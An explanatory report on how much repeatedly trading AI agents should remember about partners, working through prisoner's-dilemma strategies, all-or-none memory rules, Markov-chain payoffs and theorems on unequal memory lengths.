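# How Much Long-Lived AI Agents Should Remember About Past Partners

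## Repeated dealings and what it means to remember a partner

A repeated dealing is a series of exchanges between the same two parties, each of whom can treat the other well or badly every time. Researchers have studied such dealings since the 1950s, mostly to learn when self-interested parties cooperate without being forced to. Cooperation depends heavily on memory. A party that doesn't remember how the other behaved cannot reward good conduct or punish bad conduct, while one that remembers everything may keep punishing a mistake long after it stopped mattering.

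This subject now matters in practice because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, have begun to trade. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that companies can give agents a budget on Amazon's AWS Marketplace and have them buy software without waiting for a person's approval. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Bill Fitzgerald of the compliance company Vanta, whom Shao interviewed, expects agents to take over more of the small, high-volume purchases. These are the most likely to bring the same buyer and seller together repeatedly.

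### One round, and then another

Picture two purchasing agents, A and B, whose firms supply each other with parts every week. Each agent can deliver properly or cut corners, for instance by shipping a cheaper grade, and neither learns the other's choice until both shipments have left. Delivering properly is cooperating (C) and cutting corners is defecting (D). Suppose a week's trade is worth these points:

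| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| A defects | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. The usual letters for the payoffs are T (temptation, 5) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward, 3) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment, 1) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff, 0) for cooperating with a defector. Other numbers work if T > R > P > S. Most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that two agents do better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns cheating each other.

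If the firms trade only once, A does best to cut corners whatever B does. If B delivers, A gets 5 instead of 3, and if B cuts corners too, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

People who play the prisoner's dilemma several times in a row often behave differently. In *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak describe how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tried the game on colleagues at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. The players seemed to grow more cooperative over time, and the mathematician John Nash objected that a repeated prisoner's dilemma is a different game from a single one.

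The arithmetic supports Nash's argument. Suppose that after each week the two agents trade again with probability δ, the continuation probability, so they can expect to trade for 1/(1 − δ) weeks in all. B cooperates in the first week and afterwards copies whatever A did the week before. If A always delivers, it earns 3 points a week, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. If A always cuts corners, it earns 5 once and 1 each week from then on, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Delivering is the better plan when δ is above 1/2. A could also alternate, cutting corners one week and delivering the next, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5/(1 − δ²). Always delivering beats alternating when δ is above 2/3. With δ at 0.9, or ten weeks on average, A earns 30 points by always delivering, 14 by always cutting corners and about 26 by alternating.

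Direct reciprocity is cooperation in which how each agent treats the other depends on their past dealings. It works best when neither agent knows which round will be the last. If both know which week is the last, neither has a reason to deliver in that week, so neither has a reason to deliver in the week before, and so on back to the first week. Direct reciprocity also requires an agent to keep some record of what its partner did in their past dealings.

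Even then, cooperation is possible but not assured. By the folk theorem of game theory, any feasible average payoff can be an equilibrium when δ is high enough and each side gets at least P. Two agents that cheat each other every week forever are also in equilibrium. The outcome depends on the agents' strategies, which differ mainly in how they use past interactions.

### Four standard strategies after one bad delivery

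*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses four numbers to describe a strategy that depends only on the previous round. The numbers are the probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own move listed first. Four such strategies appear throughout the literature, and all begin by cooperating.

- Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move: (1, 0, 1, 0).
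- Generous tit-for-tat does the same but lets a defection pass with some fixed probability q: (1, q, 1, q).
- Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0: (1, 0, 0, 1).
- Grim trigger cooperates until anyone has defected once, and then defects for ever: (1, 0, 0, 0).

Suppose A and B use the same strategy and all goes well until a week when A delivers properly but B's warehouse ships the wrong grade by accident. The table shows the next five weeks, with A's move first in each pair. The row for generous tit-for-tat shows one possible run with q = 0.3.

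| Both agents use | Accident | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Points in weeks 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CD | DC | CD | DC | CD | DC | A 15, B 10 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | CD | DC | CC | CC | CC | CC | A 17, B 12 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD | DD | CC | CC | CC | CC | A 13, B 13 |
| Grim trigger | CD | DD | DD | DD | DD | DD | A 5, B 5 |

Five undisturbed weeks would have earned each agent 15 points. Under tit-for-tat, A punishes B, B punishes A for the punishment, and they continue this way until another accident interrupts them. This is a retaliation spiral, a run of mutual punishment that outlasts the act that started it. Generous tit-for-tat can fall into the same pattern, but each week there is a 30 per cent chance that the injured side forgives. Cooperation has a slightly better than even chance of resuming by week 2 and about an 83 per cent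 chance by week 5.

Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation by an odder route. A earned 0, so it switches to defection, while B earned 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and they are cooperating again in week 2. If both agents use grim trigger, they never return to cooperation.

Tit-for-tat became famous for getting the best average score in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the second tournament 25,000 times using the surviving code of all 63 entries. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repeats. It was helped by the other entries, since many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had written programs that would cooperate with tit-for-tat. When the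 researchers gave each move a 1 per cent chance of coming out wrong, tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, had already reported that win-stay, lose-shift did better in simulated evolution.

### Four questions inside "how much to remember"

Asking how much A should remember about B may mean asking any of four questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

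The standard measure of how much an agent remembers is its memory length, n, the number of most recent rounds on which its choice can depend. An agent that always defects has a memory length of 0, and the four strategies above have a memory length of 1. Two players can produce 4ⁿ different histories over n rounds, and a full memory-n strategy needs one probability for each, which means 4 probabilities when n is 1, 16 when n is 2 and 64 when n is 3. Even if each probability must be 0 or 1, there are 16 memory-one strategies and 65,536 memory-two strategies. A reactive-n strategy depends only on the partner's last n moves, which reduces the number of histories to 2ⁿ.

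Records of a partner also differ in form. Ten weeks of trade can be stored as a sequence of moves, as a count (eight good deliveries out of ten) or as a written summary such as "reliable, some trouble in March". *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) distinguishes sequences from counts. Its counting strategies respond to how often the partner cooperated in the last n rounds and ignore when. For ten rounds, this reduces 1,024 possible sequences to 11 possible counts. But an agent that keeps only the count cannot distinguish a partner who cheated only in weeks 1 and 2 from one who cheated only in weeks 9 and 10, and most buyers would want to treat the two differently. A written summary is harder to analyse than either a sequence or a count, because whoever writes it decides what to leave out.

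An agent with forty suppliers can keep a separate record of each or one general impression of how suppliers have been behaving. If it pools the records or mixes them up, its behaviour towards one partner will depend on its dealings with another. This is known as crosstalk, and it can happen by accident. The runner-up in Axelrod's second tournament, a program by Danny Champion, kept a count of the other player's cooperative moves. Knight and colleagues discovered that the code never set the count to zero at the start of a match, so a count from one opponent could carry into the match with the next. With the fault repaired, the program came twelfth. It is unclear whether the fault affected Axelrod's original run.

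The final choice is when to delete an entry. Tit-for-tat can overwrite its record every round, while a firm might delete entries after thirty days, when a contract ends, or once the partner has made amends. Counting days can give very different results from counting rounds, because thirty days cover about four deliveries between weekly traders but some 43,000 exchanges between agents that deal once a minute. The retention rule is the full policy on what enters a record, in what form, and when the agent or its operator deletes it.

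### What the agent stores and what its decision rule uses

The information an agent stores does not determine how it will behave, because its decision rule may use much less than is stored, or may let a small amount of information affect its behavior for a long time. In Axelrod's second tournament, every program received the same six numbers each turn: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the turn number, both running scores and a random number. The working part of tit-for-tat was a single line of code that returned the opponent's last move. An agent that plays tit-for-tat would act the same whether it stored records of five years of deliveries or only the latest one.

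Grim trigger is the reverse case. Hilbe and colleagues draw it as a machine with two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and no path leads back from the second to the first. An agent can run it by storing one bit that records whether anyone has defected. It counts as a memory-one strategy, since the agent's own last move shows whether the trigger has gone off. Yet one bad delivery in week 1 still determines what the agent does in week 500. An agent with a short memory in the technical sense can therefore keep punishing a partner for an old defection, and deleting old logs won't prevent this if the bit is kept.

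After its opening moves, Champion's program took into account the opponent's cooperation rate over the entire match. Every past move therefore had some bearing on the next one, but the program needed only a counter and the turn number to keep track. Glynatsi and colleagues note that some strategies cannot be assigned any finite memory length.

An agent built on a language model has to store its memory of a partner outside the model, because the model has no record of that partner unless someone puts one in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the company's interface "stateless", meaning that the developer sends the full conversation with each request. A trial feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, too soon for two agents that trade weekly. According to the same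 documentation, developers can also write the model's earlier replies themselves, so the history the model receives may never have happened. In the main experiment of *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026), the model's entire record of its partner was two sentences giving the moves and points of the previous round. The experimenters therefore set the length of the model's memory when they wrote the prompt.

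### Three yardsticks

Comparing retention rules requires criteria for a good one. Hilbe and colleagues name three principles for a strategy, which are that it should be mutually cooperative, retaliate, and correct errors. Three similar criteria can be used to judge retention rules.

Cooperation achieved is the share of rounds in which both sides cooperate or, measured in points, how close the two come to an average of 3 each. All four standard strategies average 3 against a copy of themselves when there are no mistakes, so they differ on this measure only when there are mistakes or less friendly partners.

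Recovery after error is the number of rounds that pass between a mistaken defection and the return of steady cooperation.

Resistance to exploitation concerns what a partner can gain by cheating on purpose. The strictest test is whether a strategy is a partner strategy, one that cooperates fully with its copy and against which no opponent gains by deviating. Tit-for-tat passes when δ is above 2/3, for the reason worked out earlier. Generous tit-for-tat fails if it forgives too often. Against an agent that forgives with probability q, a partner that cheats every other week averages (5 + 3q)/2 points in a very long game, which equals the 3 points a week from steady cooperation when q is 1/3 and exceeds it when q is higher. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers quickly from accidents but is easier to exploit. A partner that always cheats it collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of 3, and because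 the 5 comes first, cheating is the better plan if there is any chance that the dealings will end. Grim trigger has the lowest threshold of the four, a δ above 1/2, but it never recovers from an accident.

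## What a longer memory makes possible

Two strategies that remember one round are win-stay, lose-shift, which recovers quickly from accidents but is easy to cheat, and grim trigger, which deters cheats but never recovers from an accident. An agent that remembers two rounds can compromise by punishing for exactly two rounds and then starting afresh.

Mistakes keep happening in a long relationship, so comparing such rules requires more than following one accident for five weeks. Theorists use a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state.

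### Long-run payoffs from four probabilities

Write A's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD as (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) and B's as (q₁, q₂, q₃, q₄). Since each agent lists its own move first, a week that is CD for A is DC for B. After such a week A cooperates with probability p₂ and B with probability q₃, and the chance that both cooperate is p₂q₃. Nowak gives the full transition matrix, here with last week's outcome on the left and this week's along the top:

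| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | p₁q₁ | p₁(1 − q₁) | (1 − p₁)q₁ | (1 − p₁)(1 − q₁) |
| CD | p₂q₃ | p₂(1 − q₃) | (1 − p₂)q₃ | (1 − p₂)(1 − q₃) |
| DC | p₃q₂ | p₃(1 − q₂) | (1 − p₃)q₂ | (1 − p₃)(1 − q₂) |
| DD | p₄q₄ | p₄(1 − q₄) | (1 − p₄)q₄ | (1 − p₄)(1 − q₄) |

Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, add mistakes by replacing each probability p with (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the chance that a move comes out wrong. With ε at 1 per cent, win-stay, lose-shift changes from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (0.99, 0.01, 0.01, 0.99). If both agents play it, the matrix has only two different rows:

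| | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After CC or DD | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| After CD or DC | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Over many weeks, the share of time spent in each state settles at a fixed value. These four shares are the stationary distribution, v. They solve vM = v, where M is the matrix, so another week leaves them unchanged. In this example, both rows give CD and DC a probability of 0.0099, so each takes up 0.99 per cent of weeks. DD follows nearly all of those weeks and takes up 1.95 per cent, and CC takes up the remaining 96.07 per cent. A's average payoff is 3 × 0.9607 + 0 × 0.0099 + 5 × 0.0099 + 1 × 0.0195, or about 2.95 points a week.

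For two agents that play tit-for-tat, the four shares are a quarter each and the average is only 2.25 at any error rate above zero. When mistakes are rarer, the pair takes longer to fall out of cooperation but also longer to return to it.

### Why theory stayed with one round

The method works for any memory length n, but the matrix needs a row for each of the 4ⁿ possible histories. The number of deterministic strategies, those that never randomise, grows much faster. It is 2 to the power 4ⁿ, which gives 16 strategies for n = 1, 65,536 for n = 2 and 2⁶⁴, or about 1.84 × 10¹⁹, for n = 3. A researcher can work through all 136 pairs of memory-one strategies in an afternoon, but the memory-two strategies make more than two billion pairs. A computer that checked a billion memory-three strategies a second would need about 585 years to check each one once, even without pairing them.

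Longer strategies are also hard to interpret. The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1) is easy to understand, but a list of 16 probabilities seldom has an obvious meaning. For both reasons, most work on direct reciprocity stopped at n = 1.

### Punishing for k rounds

Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, got round the size of the search by deciding first what a good strategy must do and then working out which strategies do it. They gave the familiar requirements of cooperation, error correction and retaliation exact definitions in terms of a number of rounds k:

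- Mutual cooperation: the agent keeps cooperating after rounds in which both sides cooperated.
- Error correction: agents that share the strategy get back to mutual cooperation after at most k rounds of trouble, whatever went wrong.
- Retaliation: when the agent cooperates and its partner defects, the agent defects for at least the next k rounds.

The need to retaliate sets a minimum length for the punishment, and the need to correct errors sets a maximum. This leaves essentially one strategy for each memory length k, which Hilbe and colleagues call all-or-none, or AONₖ. An AONₖ agent cooperates if the two sides' moves matched in each of the last k rounds, and otherwise defects. AON₁ is win-stay, lose-shift.

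Suppose two agents play AON₂ and B ships the wrong grade by accident. Both agents remember the mismatch for two weeks, so both defect twice. After two weeks of DD, their remembered moves match and they cooperate again. A partner that always cheats an AON₂ agent earns 5, 1, 1, 5, 1, 1 and so on, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 against an agent playing win-stay, lose-shift.

How long the punishment has to be depends on what cheating is worth. The arithmetic is easiest in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b. Mutual cooperation then pays b − c each and mutual defection pays 0. If B cheats an AONₖ agent once, B saves c in that round. For the next k rounds both sides defect, and B loses b − c each time. Cheating gains nothing if c ≤ k(b − c), which rearranges to

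b/c ≥ (k + 1)/k.

| Rounds of punishment, k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest b/c at which cheating gains nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.1 |

An agent with a longer memory can therefore sustain cooperation that is worth much less. The paper derives the same condition, which for a general prisoner's dilemma is k ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). Hilbe and colleagues prove that when this holds, no opponent gains by deviating, even one that randomises or has a longer memory. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 1, so win-stay, lose-shift, which has k = 1, just meets the condition and a cheat breaks even.

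That calculation assumes the dealings never end. If they continue each week with probability δ, later punishments count for less, and an AON₂ agent deters cheating only if 2 ≤ 2(δ + δ²), which requires a δ of at least 0.62. With three weeks of punishment the threshold is 0.54, and as k grows it approaches grim trigger's 1/2. AON₂ can therefore deter cheating in somewhat shorter relationships than tit-for-tat, which needs a δ of 2/3, and it recovers from mistakes when paired with a copy of itself.

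Hilbe and colleagues also checked the theory by testing all 65,536 deterministic memory-two strategies at an error rate of 1 per cent. They looked for strategies that do strictly better against their own copy than any other strategy in the set would do against that copy. For b/c between 1 and 10, they found eleven that also cooperate with their copies. Four are equivalent to AON₂ and become stable at a b/c of 1.526. Another four are equivalent to AON₁ and become stable at 2.041. The remaining three are versions of AON₁ that punish a round late. The two thresholds are close to the values of 1.5 and 2 calculated for play without errors.

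The longer punishment slightly reduces cooperation. The AON₂ group cooperates with its copies in about 95 per cent of moves, compared with about 97 per cent for the AON₁ group, because every accident now leads to two rounds of mutual defection. Where b/c is well above 2, AON₁ already deters cheating and recovers sooner. The search also found 15 stable strategies that always defect against their copies, so remembering a second round makes cooperation possible at low b/c but does not guarantee it.

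### Do populations find these strategies?

To see which strategies would dominate, Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who all began as unconditional defectors. One player at a time switched to a random new strategy, which either spread to everyone or died out. Strategies that earned more were more likely to spread. Each run included ten million new strategies, and players made an unintended move 0.1 per cent of the time.

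When players could use memory-two strategies, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5. With memory-one strategies, it rose gradually and became substantial only above 2. In ten runs with b/c at 3, the memory-two strategies that lasted longest resembled AON₂. Players did not settle on win-stay, lose-shift, although it was available to them and is stable at that ratio.

An agent with one round of memory can also prolong punishment by forgiving at random. If it forgives each defection with probability 1/(k + 1), an agent that always defects faces an average of k rounds of punishment between one act of cooperation and the next. Hilbe and colleagues point out that this deters unconditional defectors at the same b/c as AONₖ, so longer memory isn't needed to keep them out. Its advantage is that it can keep unconditional cooperators from spreading. In a population of generous agents, unconditional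 cooperators do about as well as everyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards until there are enough of them to sustain defectors. All-or-none agents prevent this by exploiting unconditional cooperators. If an all-or-none agent defects by accident against one, their moves no longer match, so it keeps defecting and collects 5 points a round.

### Sequences and counts

All-or-none strategies depend on both sides' moves. Glynatsi and colleagues study the simpler reactive-n strategies, which depend only on the partner's last n moves, and ask which of them are partner strategies. They prove that if A uses a reactive-n strategy, B can do no better than follow a deterministic rule based on B's own last n moves. It is therefore enough to test each strategy against these rules instead of every possible opponent. There are 16 such rules when n is 2 and at most 256 when n is 3.

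For n = 2 in the donation game, only two kinds of cheating need checking, which are cheating every other week and cheating every week. Let p_CD be A's probability of cooperating when B cooperated two weeks ago and defected last week, and let p_DC be the same for the opposite order. If B cheats every other week, it pays c once a fortnight and receives b with probability p_DC in one week and p_CD in the next, for an expected total of (p_CD + p_DC)b − c. Steady cooperation would earn it 2(b − c), so B gains nothing by cheating this way if the average of p_CD and p_DC is at most 1 − c/(2b). To deter B from cheating every week, A's probability of cooperating after two defections must be at most 1 − c/b.

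When b/c is 2, these limits are 75 and 50 per cent. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, fails because it never punishes a single defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that cheats it every other week averages 4 points.

An agent that only counts its partner's defections over the last n moves must cooperate with certainty if it finds none. If it finds k, it must cooperate with a probability of no more than 1 − (k/n)(c/b), for any n. For example, if b/c is 2 and A counts over ten weeks, A may cooperate with a probability of up to 95 per cent after one bad delivery, 90 per cent after two and 50 per cent after ten. If moves are always carried out as intended, no partner can gain by cheating an agent that keeps to these limits, however much the partner remembers.

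So far, a count works as well as a sequence, because only the average of p_CD and p_DC matters. But the two differed when Glynatsi and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of 100, with n set to 1, 2 and 3. Longer memory clearly raised cooperation when strategies could respond to the exact sequence, but raised it much less when they could respond only to the count.

Part of the explanation is that random change rarely produces a perfect partner strategy. It more often produces near misses, such as an agent that cooperates 99 per cent of the time with a fully cooperative partner, and these survive better if they punish immediately. The strategies that evolved were therefore harsher after a defection last week than after one two weeks ago, a distinction that an agent can't make if it remembers only how many times its partner defected.

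Hilbe and colleagues had similarly found that extra memory added little when players tracked counts of both players' moves over up to three rounds. They suggest that memory also helps like-minded players coordinate again. Suppose two agents both cooperate one week and both defect the next. The counts would be the same if each had cheated the other once, in different weeks, because each agent would still have cooperated once. But an AON₂ agent would cooperate after the first fortnight, because the moves matched in both weeks, and defect after the second, because they did not.

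Counting over a moving window doesn't save storage either. To update a ten-week count, the agent must know whether the delivery that drops out of the window was good or bad, so it has to keep the whole sequence. It can discard the sequence only if it keeps a running total over the entire relationship.

A running total can be useful if it measures the right thing. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that tally how consistently the two sides have made the same move over their whole history, and cooperate once the tally passes a threshold. In simulated evolution, these agents outperformed memory-one and memory-two strategies, as well as strategies from an existing library. Like the all-or-none strategies, they track whether the two sides made the same move, which a count of the partner's good deliveries leaves out.

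### Group size, the cost of memory and the length of the dealings

Longer memory helps more in some settings than in others. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) examined public-goods games, in which contributions go into a common pot and all players share the larger benefit. They let memory length evolve along with behaviour in populations of ten players who initially remembered one round. Each contribution of 1 produced a benefit of 1.2.

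When the players met in pairs, memory lengthened over time, cooperators displaced defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defection stayed dominant. Incentives explain much of this difference. A player who withholds a contribution saves 1 but loses its own share of the 1.2 the contribution would have produced, which leaves a gain of 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. Punishment also has less effect in a large group. A buyer and a seller are a pair, so the favourable result for pairs is the relevant one for most trading agents.

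Stewart and Plotkin find that longer memory lets players punish a rare defection more effectively. This makes cooperative strategies that resist every invader more common among all possible strategies, so random change produces them more often. Such strategies resist invaders with any length of memory, and some of them remember only one round. When memory carried a substantial penalty, pairs of players evolved an intermediate amount of it, and Stewart and Plotkin conclude that no single memory length is best. The strategies they studied count both players' moves. Glynatsi and colleagues also report that longer memory helps strategies of this kind, though less than it helps strategies that use the sequence of moves.

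Error rates and how long the dealings are expected to last also matter. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) compares memory-one strategies with reactive ones, which ignore the agent's own last move, by calculating how large b/c must be before a population cooperates more than half the time. In a network where cooperation would need a b/c of 10 if each pair met only once, the paper's formula gives a threshold of 3.4 for deterministic reactive strategies and 1.9 for memory-one strategies when repetition is endless and error-free.

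An agent that remembers its own last move can tell whether a partner's defection was unprovoked or a response to its own. But using its own move as well as its partner's gives errors a second way to affect its next decision. Sun and colleagues find that memory-one strategies do better when errors are rare and the interaction is likely to continue, and that reactive strategies do better otherwise. When errors are frequent, repeated interaction can reduce cooperation among deterministic memory-one strategies.

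They find the same dependence on duration for memories of two and three rounds. If each round is followed by another with probability 1/2, a pair plays two rounds on average, and most pairs never fill a three-round memory. These calculations assume that payoffs only slightly influence which strategies spread, so the direction of the effects is more informative than the exact figures.

### One agent and an unknown partner

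Most of the evidence for longer memory therefore comes from populations that evolve under an error rate the researchers chose. But a firm that sets up one purchasing agent wants to predict how the agent will do against a supplier whose strategy the firm doesn't know.

Even the population results depend on the settings. Hilbe and colleagues assumed 100 players and rare new strategies. Nowak simulated 1,000 players with a new strategy in 1 per cent of updates, and found that memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma tried. Cooperative populations usually collapse because they drift towards strategies that are too lenient, but a steady supply of new strategies slows this drift in a large population. Under those conditions, remembering a second round made a difference mainly in other games, where two players do best by taking turns.

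In Nowak's simulations, a longer memory still helped when strategies could not randomise, except for rare errors. Memory-one players then fell short of the maximum in all the prisoner's dilemmas, while memory-two players reached it. A longer memory can thus partly replace the random forgiveness that helps an agent with a short one. This matters to an operator who wants an agent to respond to the same record in the same way every time.

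A more serious difficulty is that when new strategies are rare, simulated players mostly meet copies of themselves. AON₂ recovers in two weeks because both sides count the same two weeks. If the supplier plays tit-for-tat, it is still copying A's last defection when A returns to cooperation, A takes this as a new offence, and the cycle begins again. The table shows the pattern that repeats after a single accident by B, until another accident breaks it:

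| A's strategy | B's strategy | Repeating pattern | Average points a week for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | CD, DC | 2.5 |
| AON₁ (win-stay, lose-shift) | Tit-for-tat | CD, DC, DD | 2 |
| AON₂ | Tit-for-tat | CD, DC, DD, DD | 1.75 |
| AON₃ | Tit-for-tat | CD, DC, DD, DD, DD | 1.6 |

Each extra round of memory leaves A worse off against this ordinary partner. The all-or-none strategies remain stable, in that B could not have gained by cheating deliberately. But that stability doesn't determine what A earns from a partner that follows some other reasonable rule.

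Experiments with people strongly support having some memory. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, cooperation started at about 50 per cent in all five sessions. It fell to about 10 per cent over 140 rounds among players with no memory of their partner, but ended above 50 per cent in the four sessions with memory.

Glynatsi and colleagues' conditions are more useful to a single agent than any simulation, because they hold against every opponent. An operator can use them to check whether a proposed rule rewards cheating. Longer memory also allows strategies called friendly rivals, which Murase and Baek (2023) study in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*. Friendly rivals cooperate fully with their copies and never let any co-player earn more than they do. No memory-one strategy has both properties. The supercomputer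 search in their earlier paper, *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, found about seven trillion friendly rivals with three rounds of memory, or about one in every 2.6 million memory-three strategies. On a stricter list of 4.3 trillion, the most common way to recover from a mistake is that the agent that erred keeps cooperating while the other defects once, and then both cooperate.

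This protection works even if a friendly rival has no information about its partner. But the protection ensures only that A does no worse than B, which is also true when both agents defect every week and get 1 point each.

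## Whether it pays to remember more than the partner

In most of the models so far, both sides have the same memory length, but trading agents may not. A buyer's agent might look only at last week's delivery while the supplier's agent consults five years of logs. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) prove that the longer memory gains the supplier nothing if the game repeats indefinitely and the buyer's strategy stays fixed. They contrast this with bridge, where a player who remembers every card has an advantage over one who remembers only the last trick.

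### The player with the shorter memory sets the rules

Suppose A's choice depends only on last week, while B's can depend on any number of earlier weeks. The theorem is that for every strategy B could use against A, there is a strategy that also depends only on last week and gives both agents exactly the same long-run payoffs.

In the proof, x and y are the moves A and B make this week, h is last week's outcome, which both can use, and g is everything older, which only B can use.

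1. The agents move at the same time, and A ignores g. After a history (h, g), the probability of the moves x and y is therefore P(x | h) × P(y | h, g).
2. Many different g can lie behind the same h. Average over them, weighting each by how often it accompanies h. A's factor is the same in every term, so it moves outside the sum, which leaves P(x | h) × Σ P(y | h, g) P(g | h), summed over g.
3. That sum depends on h alone. It supplies a probability of cooperating after each of last week's four possible outcomes, so it is a memory-one strategy. Call it P(y | h).
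4. Let v(h) be the share of weeks with outcome h while B uses its full memory. By step 2, these shares satisfy v(x, y) = Σ v(h) P(x | h) P(y | h), summed over h. This is the equation vM = v for A playing against the memory-one strategy. If B switches to that strategy, the shares stay the same, and so do both payoffs.

The last step requires the Markov chain to have a single stationary distribution, and rare mistakes are enough to ensure that it does. If A remembers n weeks, the same argument works with h standing for all of them.

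Suppose A plays tit-for-tat and B cheats every fourth week. To do this, B has to remember its own last three moves and defect whenever all three were cooperative. The weeks repeat the cycle CC, CC, CD, DC, with A's move listed first, and both agents average 2.75 points a week. The table compares B's behaviour with that of its memory-one replacement.

| Last week | Share of weeks | B's next move with three weeks of memory | B's next move with one week of memory |
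|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 1/2 | C after the first such week, D after the second | C or D, each with probability 1/2 |
| CD | 1/4 | C | C |
| DC | 1/4 | C | C |

The replacement tosses a coin after each week of mutual cooperation to decide whether to cheat. The gaps between its cheats vary but still average four weeks. Half of all weeks are CC, a quarter are CD and a quarter are DC, so both agents again average 2.75.

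Press and Dyson write that, from A's side, B's older records amount to a peculiar random number generator. They conclude that whichever agent remembers less "in effect sets the rules of the game". B cannot escape this by changing its strategy from week to week, which follows from a similar averaging argument. Press and Dyson needed the theorem for their work on extortion because it let them study memory-one opponents and apply the results to all others.

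### Best replies with the same memory, or less

In *Should I Remember More Than You?*, Levínský, Neyman and Zelený (2020) ask when B needs more memory than A to get the best possible result. Their answer depends on whether A's record is recursive, meaning that each new record can be worked out from the old one and the latest round. A record of the last n rounds is recursive, and so is a running total. If A's strategy uses a recursive record, B has a best reply that uses the same record and never randomises.

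The proof treats A's record as the state of the game. A's behaviour depends only on this state, and the next state depends only on the current one and this week's moves. What B can earn from a given state therefore doesn't depend on how the game reached it, so B needs just one best move for each state.

Without a recursive record, the result can fail. In an example by Levínský and colleagues, A in effect pays B a bonus in week 2 if B chose option 1 in week 1, and another in week 4 if B chose option 2 in week 3. The record has two values, "bonus due" and "no bonus due". If B sees only that value, it can't tell week 1 from week 3, so it earns one bonus on average instead of the two it would collect by counting the weeks.

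A count of good deliveries over a moving window is not recursive either, for the reason given earlier. So if a buyer's agent uses the rule "eight good deliveries out of the last ten", a supplier who keeps the full sequence may do better than one who keeps only the count.

*Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger version of Press and Dyson's theorem. If A's record is recursive and covers a limited number of rounds, B can replace any strategy, however complex, with one based on the same record without changing either agent's expected payoff. This holds for any δ below 1 and any point values for the outcomes. In the tit-for-tat example, if δ is 0.9 and both agents begin by cooperating, the replacement must cheat after mutual cooperation with probability 0.39 instead of 0.5.

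The same averaging works when A's memory is coarse instead of short. In an example from the paper, A cooperates with probability 1 if both players cooperated in the last round, 1/4 if only one did, and 0 if neither did. B cooperates with probability 3/4 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after mutual defection, 1 after it alone defected, and 1/4 after it alone cooperated. Rounds in which B alone cooperated are three times as common as rounds in which it alone defected. B can therefore forget which of them cooperated and use the average probability, (1 + 3 × 1/4)/4 = 7/16, after either kind of round, without changing either player's payoff.

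LaPorte and colleagues call a set of strategies payoff-complete if any result that is possible against a member of the set is also possible using another member. They call it best-reply-complete if it contains a best reply to each of its members. Memory-one strategies have both properties, but strategies that look only at the partner's last two moves have neither. For example, in a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, one such agent always cooperates if its partner cooperated in both of the last two rounds, cooperates 85 per cent of the time if the partner cooperated in one, and never cooperates otherwise. A copy of this agent gets 2 points a round against it, and no other strategy that looks only at the partner's last two moves gets more. A partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting gets 2.05. This partner has a shorter memory, but it remembers its own last move, which the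 other strategies ignore.

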